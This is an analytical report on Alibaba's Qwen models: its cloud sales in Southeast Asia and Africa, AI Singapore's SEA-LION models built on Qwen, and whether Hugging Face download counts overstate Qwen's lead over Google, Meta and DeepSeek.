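Alibaba opened its AI Global Competency Center in Singapore in July 2025 to turn this infrastructure into AI sales. It designed the centre to support more than 5,000 businesses and 100,000 developers. Developers get curated data, technical help and token credits, which pay for some use of hosted models. The credits encourage them to start with Model Studio instead of downloading a model. Alibaba also planned to work with more than 120 universities and other institutions around the world to train 100,000 AI professionals a year. These numbers were targets at the opening, so they don't show how many people the centre has reached.

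The company has also named customers in the region, though some of them buy no Qwen services.

| Customer | Country | What it gets from Alibaba | Does it use Qwen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoTo | Indonesia | Data platform and databases | Not in the work Alibaba described |
| VisionTech | Singapore | Rented servers and a language model | Yes, as one of its core models |
| Lion Parcel | Indonesia | Model Studio | Yes, Qwen-VL-Plus |
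| PRO-NET | Malaysia | Data systems and Model Studio | Probably, but Alibaba didn't name the model |
| Loomi | Malaysia | Model Studio | No, it uses Alibaba's video and image models |

GoTo, which runs ride-hailing and payment services, is the largest of these customers. In six months it moved tens of petabytes of business data to MaxCompute, Alibaba's system for analysing large data sets, and its lending arm runs more than 500 small programs on Alibaba databases. GoTo could have bought these ordinary cloud services from Alibaba if Qwen didn't exist, so it's easy to overstate Qwen's reach by counting such customers. But like the Jakarta bank, GoTo already has its data in place with a supplier it trusts. In a note beside its article *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*, Computer Weekly reported that half of GoTo's infrastructure had moved to Alibaba Cloud and described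 the move as preparation for AI projects.

VisionTech rents Alibaba's servers and uses Qwen to handle conversations that switch between languages such as English, Chinese and Malay. Alibaba says VisionTech cut its infrastructure costs by more than 25%, a saving that came from the servers and Alibaba's presence in the region rather than from Qwen. VisionTech's chief executive, Lim Hui Jie, credited Qwen's handling of several languages with giving the company an edge.

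PRO-NET, a Malaysian electric vehicle company, comes closest to the path Alibaba hopes customers will follow. Alibaba Cloud (2026) reported in March that PRO-NET first used its cloud for data and then began building an internal chatbot on Model Studio. PRO-NET plans to extend the chatbot to customers and to the screens in its cars. All five examples come from Alibaba's own announcements, which feature successes. They are good evidence that companies in the region can buy Qwen together with cloud services, but Alibaba hasn't published how many do.

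### How AI Singapore built a regional model on Qwen

Alibaba's most prominent Qwen partner in the region is AI Singapore, a public research programme that Singapore's National Research Foundation launched. AI Singapore began the SEA-LION project in 2023 because the leading models handled Southeast Asian languages poorly. According to Tan's *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025), SEA-LION is one of two models in a national programme worth S$70 million (about US$51 million). In November 2025, TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) reported that the project had switched from Meta's models to Qwen.

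Alibaba supplied the Qwen3-32B model for Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 and gave technical help with the later stages of training, while AI Singapore prepared the regional data, optimized the model and tested it, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025).

AI Singapore started with what it calls continued pre-training, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token in raw text, as in its original training, but on text mostly from the region. The team sampled about 100 billion tokens from a collection of more than a trillion in Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT (Instruct model)* (2025). The sample mixed web pages, computer code, existing open data sets and text written by other models, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4 32B IT 4BIT*.

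Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so the regional text added only about 0.3%. Starting from an open model is attractive because it already has general knowledge and reasoning. AI Singapore got these for free and spent its own budget on the languages.

The team then fine-tuned the model on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs to teach it to follow instructions. Finally, it merged the weights of separately trained versions into one model. AI Singapore released the model under the MIT licence and warned that it had not trained the model for safety and that developers should do so themselves.

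In its announcement, Alibaba presented two features as advantages for local developers. The first was a tokenizer that works better for the region's languages, which AI Singapore got by keeping Qwen's own tokenizer unchanged. The second was the model's ability to run on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. At 8 bits the weights would take up all of that memory, so in practice the claim applies to the 4-bit copy, which suits a small business without a server.

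AI Singapore tested the model on SEA-HELM, its own set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, which covers skills such as translation, summarizing, reasoning and knowledge of local culture. The team wrote the prompts in the language being tested, gave the model no worked examples and averaged the results of eight runs. Some tests measure whether the model follows instructions, and a correct answer in the wrong language counts as a failure. In the conversation test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared each of the model's replies with its own and picked the better one.

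At its launch, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. That is impressive for a model with 32 billion, but AI Singapore both built the model and ran the tests. Alibaba's announcement also gave the rank without a score, so readers couldn't tell how close the second-placed model was. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper about another Southeast Asian language model, states that AI Singapore had published no technical report on this generation as of February 2026.

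### What SEA-LION owes to Alibaba's cloud

AI Singapore didn't need Alibaba Cloud to get Qwen3-32B, because anyone could download it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Beyond the free files, Alibaba contributed its engineers' time. This supports the distribution argument, since a small laboratory with no office in Singapore would have found such help harder to offer. But neither Alibaba's announcement nor AI Singapore's description of the model says that the training took place in Alibaba's data centres.

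Google gave the same project more support, supplying both a base model and the cloud used for training. AI Singapore built another version of SEA-LION v4 on Google's Gemma 3 and trained it on Google Cloud, where Google's tools made each training step almost twice as fast, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. The Gemma version has 27 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion additional tokens in 11 languages, five times as many as the Qwen version. Google DeepMind reported that it ranked fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM and first for Tamil and Filipino. It also runs on a laptop with 32 GB of memory.

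AI Singapore added Qwen to a mixed collection of models, although reports described this as a switch. The page for its *SEA-LION v4* lists models built on Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, the Swiss public model. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced that version 4.5, from May 2026, was again mixed, based on Qwen3.6-27B and a small Gemma 4 model. The team used the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as a teacher for the Qwen version, so it also benefited from Alibaba's range of model sizes.

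Then in September 2026 AI Singapore published a version based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that further training raised the larger model's score on an updated SEA-HELM from 49.30 to 63.44. The biggest gains were in Tamil, from 21.83 to 56.35, and Burmese, from 4.98 to 31.35. The teacher model and the training software also came from Nvidia.

AI Singapore chose Nemotron despite its inefficiency with some regional languages. The team found that the smaller model's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did, so less text fits in the context window and training is less effective. Nvidia sells chips and doesn't have a cloud network like Alibaba's, so a company can evidently win an important regional partner without one. Open weights make it easy to switch models, because the team can reuse its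 data and tests.

SEA-LION has directly added very little to Qwen's download lead. On a page last updated in June 2026, the Hub showed about 1,320 downloads for the 32B Qwen version and 2,920 for an 8B version that also reads images. Those figures cover only recent downloads, and companies may also get the models from AI Singapore's own site. Still, the figures are tiny next to Qwen's total, which Alibaba puts at more than 3 billion across all sites. The project probably helps Alibaba mainly as a recommendation, because a government programme's choice can reassure companies considering a Chinese model.

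### The 380 billion yuan plan

Alibaba is spending heavily to extend the network. In February 2025 it committed 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That total covers the whole company's infrastructure, and much of it will go to data centres in China. Alibaba has not published the share for Southeast Asia or Africa.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company would spend more than this but gave no new total. A year later Alibaba set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, Ma reported. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The new target is for power, not spending, and covers a longer period, so it can't be used to calculate how much the spending plan has grown.

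Alibaba Cloud grew from 29 regions and 87 availability zones in May 2025 to 31 regions and 107 zones in September 2026. Besides Johor, it opened data centres in Paris in June (Huang, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud expands in France amid Europe’s data sovereignty push*). In August it added a third data centre in South Korea (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud adds a third data center in South Korea*) and opened its first region in Brazil, with two data centres (Tanner, *Alibaba Cloud launches first cloud region in Brazil with agentic AI services*).

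In the year to September 2027, Alibaba plans to open its first cloud regions in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands and to expand in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong. The plan does not include Africa. Neither did the three-year expansion Wu outlined in July 2025, which covered China, Japan, South Korea, Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Europe and the Americas, according to The Exchange Asia's *Alibaba Launches New AI Cloud Centres in Malaysia and the Philippines*.

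### Africa

Bloomberg cited both Africa and Southeast Asia to explain Qwen's reach, but the evidence for Africa is much weaker. Rai's single sentence mentions no African country, customer or data centre, and there is little public information about them elsewhere.

Alibaba Cloud's main route into South Africa is BCX, the information-technology arm of the phone company Telkom, which agreed in 2022 to sell Alibaba's cloud services to South African businesses. Companies there can buy from a local supplier, with local staff and a local contract, as the distribution argument requires. But the deal predates Qwen, which Alibaba first released in 2023, and Alibaba has not published figures for Qwen sales through BCX. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei all have cloud regions in South Africa, so Alibaba has no obvious advantage in the continent's most developed cloud market.

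The best-documented recent project is in Senegal, which hosted the Youth Olympic Games in Dakar in autumn 2026. Alibaba Cloud built the computer systems for the broadcasts, ticket sales and electronic visas, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Cloud Powers Africa’s First Olympic Event in Bid to Win* (2026). The company had no public cloud site in the country, so it installed a private cloud, which serves one customer at a location that customer chooses. Senegal's government will take over the whole system after the Games and use it as a national cloud.

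This is a different business from Model Studio. The government pays Alibaba to build the system, and the data can stay in Senegal under the government's control. Liu Guohua, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said that the project might just break even and that international work could be less than 5% of the private cloud business, although it took close to half of the investment. Alibaba is therefore treating such projects as a way into new markets. Senegal could later run Qwen on its national cloud, since the weights work on any suitable computer, but Yicai Global's report describes no plan to do so.

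Alibaba Cloud's other links to Africa are even weaker. In 2025 it signed a preliminary agreement to give Al-Futtaim, a Dubai group that operates in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia, access to AI models, but the agreement didn't specify any African project. The African trade press covered Alibaba's presentation of new models and its restated investment plan that September, but Benamara (2025), in *Alibaba Cloud Commits RMB 380 Billion to AI and Cloud*, reported no African customer or data centre. The training targets that Alibaba announced in Singapore were worldwide, with no share specified for Africa.

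Better signs of Qwen in Africa come from outside the cloud business. Transsion, a Chinese company whose Tecno phones sell widely on the continent, put Qwen on its Phantom V Fold2, KrASIA reported. The model can summarize documents and hold conversations offline, which is useful where mobile data is expensive or unreliable. However, the Fold2 is an expensive folding phone, and KrASIA gave no African sales figures. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models for the country's languages on Qwen3 in 2025. Both Transsion and Sunbird needed a model they could adapt and run themselves, and neither use depends on a nearby Alibaba data centre.

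## The case that download counts overstate the lead

The Hub counts file requests, so an automated test can add to Qwen's total every hour even if it is of no use to anyone. This affects the comparison with Google and Meta only if it inflates Qwen's count more than theirs, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### How the Hub counts a download

A large model may consist of dozens of files, so counting each one would turn one download into dozens. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub avoids this by counting requests for certain files only. By default, it counts each request for config.json, a short text file that describes the model's design, as one download.

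The Hub's download count includes both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for details about it, such as its size. Programs that already have a model often send a HEAD request when they start, to check whether their saved copy is up to date, so the count can rise without anyone downloading the weights.

Hugging Face counts GGUF files differently, adding one download for each file. A volunteer's repository might hold the same model at ten levels of compression, and someone who copies the whole repository adds ten downloads. Hugging Face accepts this because most people download only one file.

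Automated tests probably add far more. If a programmer's software uses Qwen3-0.6B and is tested after every change on four temporary machines with empty disks, each machine downloads the model again. Ten changes a day would produce 40 downloads, or 14,600 a year, from one person who may never use the model outside of testing. A bank that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand of its own servers adds only one download, even if millions of customers use the model.

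Hugging Face counts everything that one IP address fetches from a data set within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. It has no such rule for models, and its *Publisher Analytics* warns publishers that their download figures are "not deduplicated by user".

Hugging Face's most expensive plan gives publishers a log of every request for their models, with the country, the type of request and a scrambled code for each user or internet address. Alibaba could use such a log to estimate how many separate users Qwen has and how many are in Southeast Asia or Africa. Those estimates would help to test both the download lead and the claim about Qwen's reach. Alibaba's email, as Rai reported it, contained neither figure.

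Automated downloads probably inflate Qwen's count more than DeepSeek's. Lambert and Brand write that tests and repeated requests affect small models most, and that developers often use one small model to test code for every model with the same design. Qwen has many small models and changes its designs often, while DeepSeek's huge models are impractical for quick tests.

Automated downloads may inflate Google's and Meta's counts even more than Alibaba's, because old software keeps requesting old models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found a disproportionate number of downloads for models released before 2023 and attributed this to outdated programs that load the models without really using them. One of its examples is OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022. Automatic tests for vLLM, a program for serving models, kept downloading it long after most people had switched to other models. Qwen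 had no open models before 2023, so these downloads don't raise its count.

### How the totals fit together

Published totals for Qwen range from 600 million to more than 3 billion, mainly because they cover different periods, sites and types of model.

| Total | Period | What it covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 600 million | To November 2025 | Alibaba Cloud's open models, sites not specified | Alibaba |
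| 700 million | To January 2026 | Qwen on the Hub | The Qwen team |
| 942 million | To March 2026 | Qwen language models on the Hub | Lambert and Brand |
| 2.045 billion | January to July 2026 | Qwen on the Hub | Hugging Face |
| More than 3 billion | Disputed | Qwen on all platforms | Alibaba |

The November figure comes from a text about Qwen on the World Internet Conference's website (2025). It is consistent with the Qwen team's figure of 700 million two months later, since Lambert and Brand counted 87.5 million Qwen downloads in December alone.

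The dispute about the last row is between Rai's six months and the cumulative reading, which China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) shares with eWeek. The arithmetic supports the cumulative reading:

0.7 billion by January + 2.045 billion from January to July = 2.745 billion

The Hub alone therefore accounted for more than nine-tenths of the total at the end of July. Qwen averaged about 9.6 million Hub downloads a day over those seven months, so the first two weeks of August would have added roughly 135 million. That leaves a little over 100 million for ModelScope and every other site.

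Rai's "past six months" is most likely a mistake. The six-month version requires many more downloads from the other sites. Even if all 2.045 billion of the Hub's downloads had fallen within those six months, ModelScope and the other sites would have had to supply another 955 million. Qwen's all-time total would then have been at least 3.7 billion, and Alibaba would have had an obvious reason to announce that larger number.

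The sum is approximate. The Qwen team's figure may include part of January, which Hugging Face's figure also covers, and the two may not count the same models. The remainder for other sites looks small, given how many Qwen derivatives ModelScope seems to hold. Perhaps ModelScope counts downloads more strictly, or the total Alibaba gave as "more than 3 billion" was well above 3 billion.

Lambert and Brand's 942 million is lower than these numbers because it stops earlier and covers less. Their March figures run only to the end of February, and their data leave out embedding models and image generators. They also removed suspicious spikes from the figures up to July 2025. Their total for all companies' language models by March 2026 is 2.04 billion, which is easy to confuse with Hugging Face's 2.045 billion for Qwen alone.

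Their later data confirm that Qwen's downloads rose quickly after February. By 23 May, the 27 Qwen models in their May rankings together had about 1.32 billion downloads, 375 million more than the whole family's total in March. The spikes they had removed from the earlier figure could explain some of that difference, but probably not most of it.

Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, put 2025 downloads of the smaller Qwen2.5 models alone at more than 750 million. That is more than the Qwen team reported for all Qwen models since 2023. They also put 2025 downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at over 500 million, whereas Lambert and Brand count 476 million for all Llama models by March 2026. Since both figures are higher than the other counts, Praas and colleagues probably used a broader measure, perhaps one that includes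 other people's copies of the models. By their count, the smaller Qwen2.5 models had about 1.5 times as many downloads as Llama 3.1 and 3.2, a much smaller lead than the headlines of August 2026 suggested.

The Hub's own counter isn't fully reliable either. In June 2026, a user of Hugging Face's forum recorded the all-time totals of three popular models and found that they were falling, which a cumulative total should never do. According to the thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, a drop of 8.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4%. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue the team was working on, but didn't give the cause. Errors of 10% would hardly affect a lead of 4.9 to 1, but they are a reason not to rely on the third decimal place of 2.045 billion.

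### A small search model with more downloads than Google and Meta

The most downloaded model on the Hub is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model for text search that most people have never heard of. It is not a Qwen model, and it has about 22 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the number in the smallest Qwen3.

This one model had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, three-quarters of the total for all Qwen models and 2.4 times the combined total for Google and Meta. In Friedman's snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July, it had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's downloads. If that is a 30-day count, which is what the Hub normally displays, seven months at the same rate would come to about 1.8 billion.

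The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is small, free and several years old, and many tutorials and search tools load it by default. Its huge download total mostly reflects how often programs request it when they start up, so nobody treats the total as evidence that it is the world's leading AI model. Some of Qwen's downloads, particularly those of its smallest models, must also come from programs starting up.

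The comparison also shows how much Qwen's lead depends on which competitors are included. Alibaba's claim to first place holds for families of models, and most clearly for language models. MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026), a company blog post, covers the 1,000 most downloaded models of every type. Qwen still ranks first in that group, with 18.5% of downloads. Among language models alone, a count for September 2026 puts its share at about half.

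### Who gets credit for a copy

That September count also depends on who gets credit for modified copies. When someone downloads Unsloth's quantized version of a Qwen model, the download could be credited to Unsloth, which uploaded the file, or to Alibaba, which trained the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats both choices as valid and uses each for different purposes.

Counting downloads by uploader shows whose files people choose, but it can rank companies that train few models at the top. In that study's ranking for the year to August 2025, the leading developer was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. This account repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on personal computers. None of the ten most downloaded models in the same ranking came from Qwen's own account, but one was a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B prepared by another group.

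Counting by original model gives a better idea of whose work others depend on. It requires tracing each copy or fine-tuned version back through its parents to the first model in the chain. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026. These count for DeepSeek by uploader but for Alibaba by original model, although most people want the model because of DeepSeek's extra training. Downloads of AI Singapore's SEA-LION models would likewise be divided among Alibaba, Google and Nvidia. Like the derivative counts, this method misses unlabelled copies.

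The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) takes the September figure from Model Pulse, a daily record of the Hub's download numbers. AI models write the news site's articles, so its figures need checking against others. *Open Weights, Counted* credited each download to the maker of the original model and found that Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose from 7% in July 2024 to 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026. Meta's share fell to 4.6%. Between September 2025 and September 2026, Meta's monthly downloads fell by only 19%, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million, but the total for all companies grew 2.8-fold.

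These figures are consistent with each other. If 40.8 million downloads are 4.6% of the total, the total was about 887 million and Qwen's 51% was about 452 million. The Stochastic Parrot reports that 38% of Qwen's downloads went to copies on other accounts, which leaves about 280 million for Qwen's own. Hugging Face's figure of 2.045 billion over seven months averages 292 million a month, very close to that estimate.

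The match suggests that Hugging Face's figure covers only Qwen's own repositories. If so, the headline numbers probably understate Qwen's position on this point, because adding the copies in other repositories would raise its monthly total by about 60%. It would also increase the lead over Meta, from nine times in the summer figures to about eleven times in September. Copies matter even more to Mistral, the French developer, which got 70% of its downloads from them, and much less to OpenAI, which got 8%.

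### What Google's 418 million may leave out

The comparison with Google is less secure, because neither Rai nor China Daily explains which of Google's accounts and models the 418 million figure covers. Over the years, Google has published many models on the Hub besides Gemma, its family of open language models. One of them is BERT, a 2018 model that many companies still use to sort and search text. BERT's files are in a separate account, google-bert, so a count of Google's main account would not include them.

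The September data suggest that Hugging Face's figure for Google leaves out something large. The Stochastic Parrot gives Google 199 million downloads outside language models in that month, while Hugging Face's 418 million for January to July averages only about 60 million a month. Some of the gap arises because the September figure includes other people's versions of Google's models. Google's downloads may also have grown over the summer, but they would have had to more than triple to explain the whole gap.

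In September, Qwen's language models had about 452 million downloads, including copies. The Stochastic Parrot lists the three leaders outside language models, and the third, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), had 168 million. Qwen isn't among the three, so its embedding and other models had fewer than that, and its total was below 620 million. Google had at least 199 million, not counting Gemma. By this rough calculation, Qwen's lead over Google was at most about 3 to 1, compared with 4.9 to 1 in the figures Hugging Face published in August.

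The account in first place, nreimers, belongs to Nils Reimers, a researcher who uploaded the small model from which all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was made. Tracing models to their origin therefore credits his account with 258 million downloads in a month, more than Google's, although most of the people who made those downloads have never visited his account.

A lead of 3 to 1 would still be large. Readers should compare Qwen with Gemma to judge whether developers prefer it to Google's current language models, but include BERT to judge whose models run in the most software. The 418 million figure may not measure either exactly.

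### One download per user per day

Counting people instead of requests is the best way to exclude automated downloads, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* comes closest to doing this. It uses Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. An automated test that fetches a model 40 times in a day therefore counts once, but a test that runs every day still counts 365 times a year. The paper also excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads.

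Under this stricter rule, the whole Hub had only 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, about as many as Qwen alone had in seven months of 2026 on the ordinary count. A data set on Hugging Face that runs to February 2026 lists a single repository with 2.69 billion ordinary downloads, which is more than that five-year total. Qwen's 2.045 billion downloads could therefore represent a far smaller number of users returning on different days.

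To exclude old models that only software still requests, the team also ranked developers by their newest models. For models created in the year to August 2025, the results were very different from the usual rankings:

| Account | Share of downloads | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Copies for personal computers |
| deepseek-ai | 9.6% | DeepSeek's own models |
| comfy | 5.4% | Copies for image-making software |
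| Qwen | 4.6% | Alibaba's own Qwen models |
| stable-diffusion | 3.6% | Image generators |

DeepSeek had twice Qwen's share, but Lambert and Brand's ordinary download counts put Qwen ahead, with 325 million by September 2025, while DeepSeek had reached only 128 million by the following January. Repeated requests are a likely reason for much of the difference between the two measures, though Lambert and Brand also cover only language models and include older ones.

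This is the strongest evidence that ordinary download counts exaggerate Qwen's lead, at least over its Chinese rivals, but it has two weaknesses. The ranking credits copies to their uploaders, so many of the downloads under lmstudio-community may be of Qwen models. It also ends before Qwen3.5 and the rapid growth of 2026, and DeepSeek had an exceptional 2025 because its R1 model, which alone accounted for 2.8% of the downloads, made news around the world. Qwen may well lead by now under the same rule, but outsiders can't check because the study's public dashboard uses the Hub's less precise published figures.

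### Downloads compared with use

OpenRouter, the service that passes developers' requests to hosted models, counts tokens, which reflect use more closely than downloads do. A model that thousands of programs load but nobody prompts would add no tokens. Lambert and Brand obtained OpenRouter's monthly figures for open models, and Qwen does much worse in them than in downloads.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models handled up to 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025. By January 2026, DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had reached 27.2% without a comparable number of downloads. Xiaomi had released its model, MiMo-V2-Flash, only the month before.

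Chinese models together had 72.7% of the tokens that January. Subtracting DeepSeek and Xiaomi leaves only 14.4% for Alibaba and all other Chinese developers combined. In February, Qwen had more than twice as many downloads as eight other leading developers combined, including DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI.

The Hub and OpenRouter figures differ partly because people use the models in different ways. DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so most developers rent access to them, and Hub downloads miss much of DeepSeek's use. A small Qwen model runs on a laptop, and a developer who has it there has no reason to pay someone else to host it, so much of Qwen's use doesn't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

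| Use of an open model | Adds to the Hub's count? | Adds to OpenRouter's count? |
|---|---|---|
| A Nairobi firm runs Qwen on its own computer | Yes, when it fetches the files | No |
| Lion Parcel sends documents to Model Studio | No | No |
| A programmer uses DeepSeek through OpenRouter | No | Yes, for every token |
| An automatic test loads Qwen3-0.6B | Yes, every time | No |

OpenRouter also misses customers who buy directly from a model's developer or from a large cloud company, which is how Alibaba sells Qwen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected it as a main source for this reason. The study describes OpenRouter's range of models and users as limited and its figures as skewed towards models that developers can't easily rent elsewhere.

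The figures OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand also cover only the ten most used open models each month. If a company had eight models with 2% of the tokens each, and the tenth-ranked model had 3%, the company would handle 16% of all tokens but appear in the data with none. This gap is more likely to understate Alibaba's share than DeepSeek's, because Alibaba's users are spread over many models. For the same reason, Meta's fall from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August means only that none of its models remained in the top ten.

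Because of these gaps, we can't say that DeepSeek has more users than Qwen. The January figures are also almost a year old, and shares on OpenRouter change quickly because a developer can switch models by editing one line of code. But the figures are a good reason to doubt that Qwen's lead in downloads over other Chinese companies reflects an equal lead in use. Qwen's position is weaker still against closed models, since open models of every kind accounted for only 20% of AI use by tokens in Mozilla data cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

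### Other evidence of a shift to Chinese models

Lambert and Brand list most of these objections. They reply that all the usage data they could find correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. They add that some errors make download counts too low, since a large company may download a model only once and many people in China get theirs from ModelScope.

The reply is convincing on the shift from American to Chinese models. Lambert and Brand's download counts date the shift to late July 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which uses a stricter rule and covers a wider range of models, gives Chinese developers 17.1% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American ones. The two studies treat automated requests very differently but put the change at about the same time. On OpenRouter, which doesn't depend on the Hub, the Chinese share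 of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months.

Chinese open models led in tests of quality before they led in downloads. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the top open model was Chinese from December 2024. This makes the shift in downloads more believable, since users had a reason to switch. But Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in downloads, because open models are free and people tend to take the best one. A company with five times the downloads may therefore have models that are only slightly better.

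The reply is much weaker as a defence of Qwen's own lead. Qwen had 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese language models by March 2026, or 82%. In the January OpenRouter figures, it had at most a fifth of the tokens that went to Chinese models, because DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the rest.

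## Whether the range of models caused the lead

Even if Qwen's lead in use is smaller than its lead in downloads, the download lead still needs an explanation. People who credit the range of models are claiming that Alibaba would have far fewer downloads with a narrower catalogue. Nobody can test this directly, so the evidence comes from which models people download, companies with more or fewer models than Alibaba, the order of events, and how individual models do against others of their size.

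### Which Qwen models carry the total

In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand. Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI had 32.8 million combined. The six models were fewer than a tenth of the 66 Qwen3 models.

Those six models can't explain the whole lead, though. They supplied about a fifth of Qwen's 153.6 million downloads that month. Without them, Qwen would still have had about 121 million, or 1.7 times the total for eight other leading developers.

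The table below adds up the Qwen models in each top-ten list from May 2026 and compares the total with that of the strongest other family.

| Size class | Qwen models in the top ten | Their downloads | Share of the list's downloads | Strongest other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 4 | 186 million | 62% | Google's Gemma models, 54 million |
| 1–5B | 7 | 681 million | 81% | Llama, 163 million |
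| 7–9B | 4 | 292 million | 45% | Llama, 268 million |
| 10–50B | 4 | 111 million | 40% | gpt-oss, 68 million |
| 50–100B | 3 | 28 million | 32% | Llama, 48 million |
| 100–250B | 4 | 15 million | 20% | gpt-oss, 38 million |
| Over 250B | 1 | 4 million | 3% | DeepSeek, 71 million |

Five models account for 54% of Qwen's 1.32 billion downloads in these lists:

- Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million)
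- Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (175 million)
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (133.8 million)
- Qwen3-0.6B (108 million)
- Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (89.4 million)

Together they had 713 million downloads, more than the 537 million for all 16 Llama models in the lists. The eight Qwen models above 50 billion parameters had 47 million, less than 4% of the Qwen total. If Alibaba had never published those eight, its download lead would look almost the same.

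Lambert and Brand write that the largest models are the only class in which Qwen lacks a significant lead. But in their own lists, Llama is ahead between 50 and 100 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, has more than twice the downloads of the four Qwen models in its class. Counting models below tenth place could narrow these gaps, since Alibaba publishes many versions of its large models.

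Qwen leads Llama by 780 million downloads across the seven lists, and models under 5 billion parameters account for 704 million of that, or 90%. The two families are nearly level among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the range that includes Meta's most popular model. Automated tests inflate the download counts of small models most, so the figures are least reliable for the sizes where Qwen's lead is largest.

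Alibaba offers small models in unusually closely spaced sizes. Its seven models in the 1–5B list come in 1.5, 1.7, 2, 3 and 4 billion parameters, while Meta's three come in 1 and 3 billion. Qwen has 2.3 times as many models in that list as Llama and 1.8 times the downloads per model, so its total downloads are 4.2 times as large. Having more models therefore accounts for somewhat more of the gap than having more downloads per model, but only if the extra models brought in extra users. Some people who chose the 1.7B model would presumably have taken the 1.5B one if the 1.7B hadn't been available.

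The variety of model types also contributed to the lead. Qwen models that take images as well as text had 395 million downloads, 30% of Qwen's total in the lists, and one of them is the most downloaded of all 70 models. Meta's only comparable entry, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, had 17.9 million. Even without its vision models, Qwen would have had 1.7 times Llama's total.

The rest of the catalogue adds few downloads directly, which is normal on the Hub. By July 2026, 1.5% of all model repositories had 99.2% of the downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. A wide catalogue could still have helped Alibaba find its hits. A company can't easily predict that a 2-billion-parameter vision model will be its most popular product, and it doesn't have to if it publishes models at every size.

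### Companies with many models and companies with few

Releasing many models does not seem to be enough to catch up with Alibaba. Nvidia and AMD each added more than 200 repositories in the first seven months of 2026, while Alibaba added only about 60 between January and August. Yet Lambert and Brand found that Nvidia's models had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. Qwen had about five times as many in February alone.

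The two chip makers are an imperfect test because they have many repositories but lack Alibaba's range of models. 华尔街见闻 reported that AMD uploaded many converted copies of very large models but released no original base model above 100 billion parameters in that period. More conversions of other companies' very large models don't help a developer who needs a small general-purpose model. These cases show that the number of repositories is a poor measure of range, which also applies to Alibaba's 460.

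Chinese rivals make a fairer comparison. Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and Tencent increased its releases eight- or ninefold, according to Hugging Face's spring review (2026). An automated news digest, news.baeke.info (2026), lists both Tencent and Alibaba as covering the full range of model sizes. Neither Baidu nor Tencent has a model among the 70 in the May lists. Both started later than Alibaba and may still be building a following, but a wide range of models doesn't attract one quickly.

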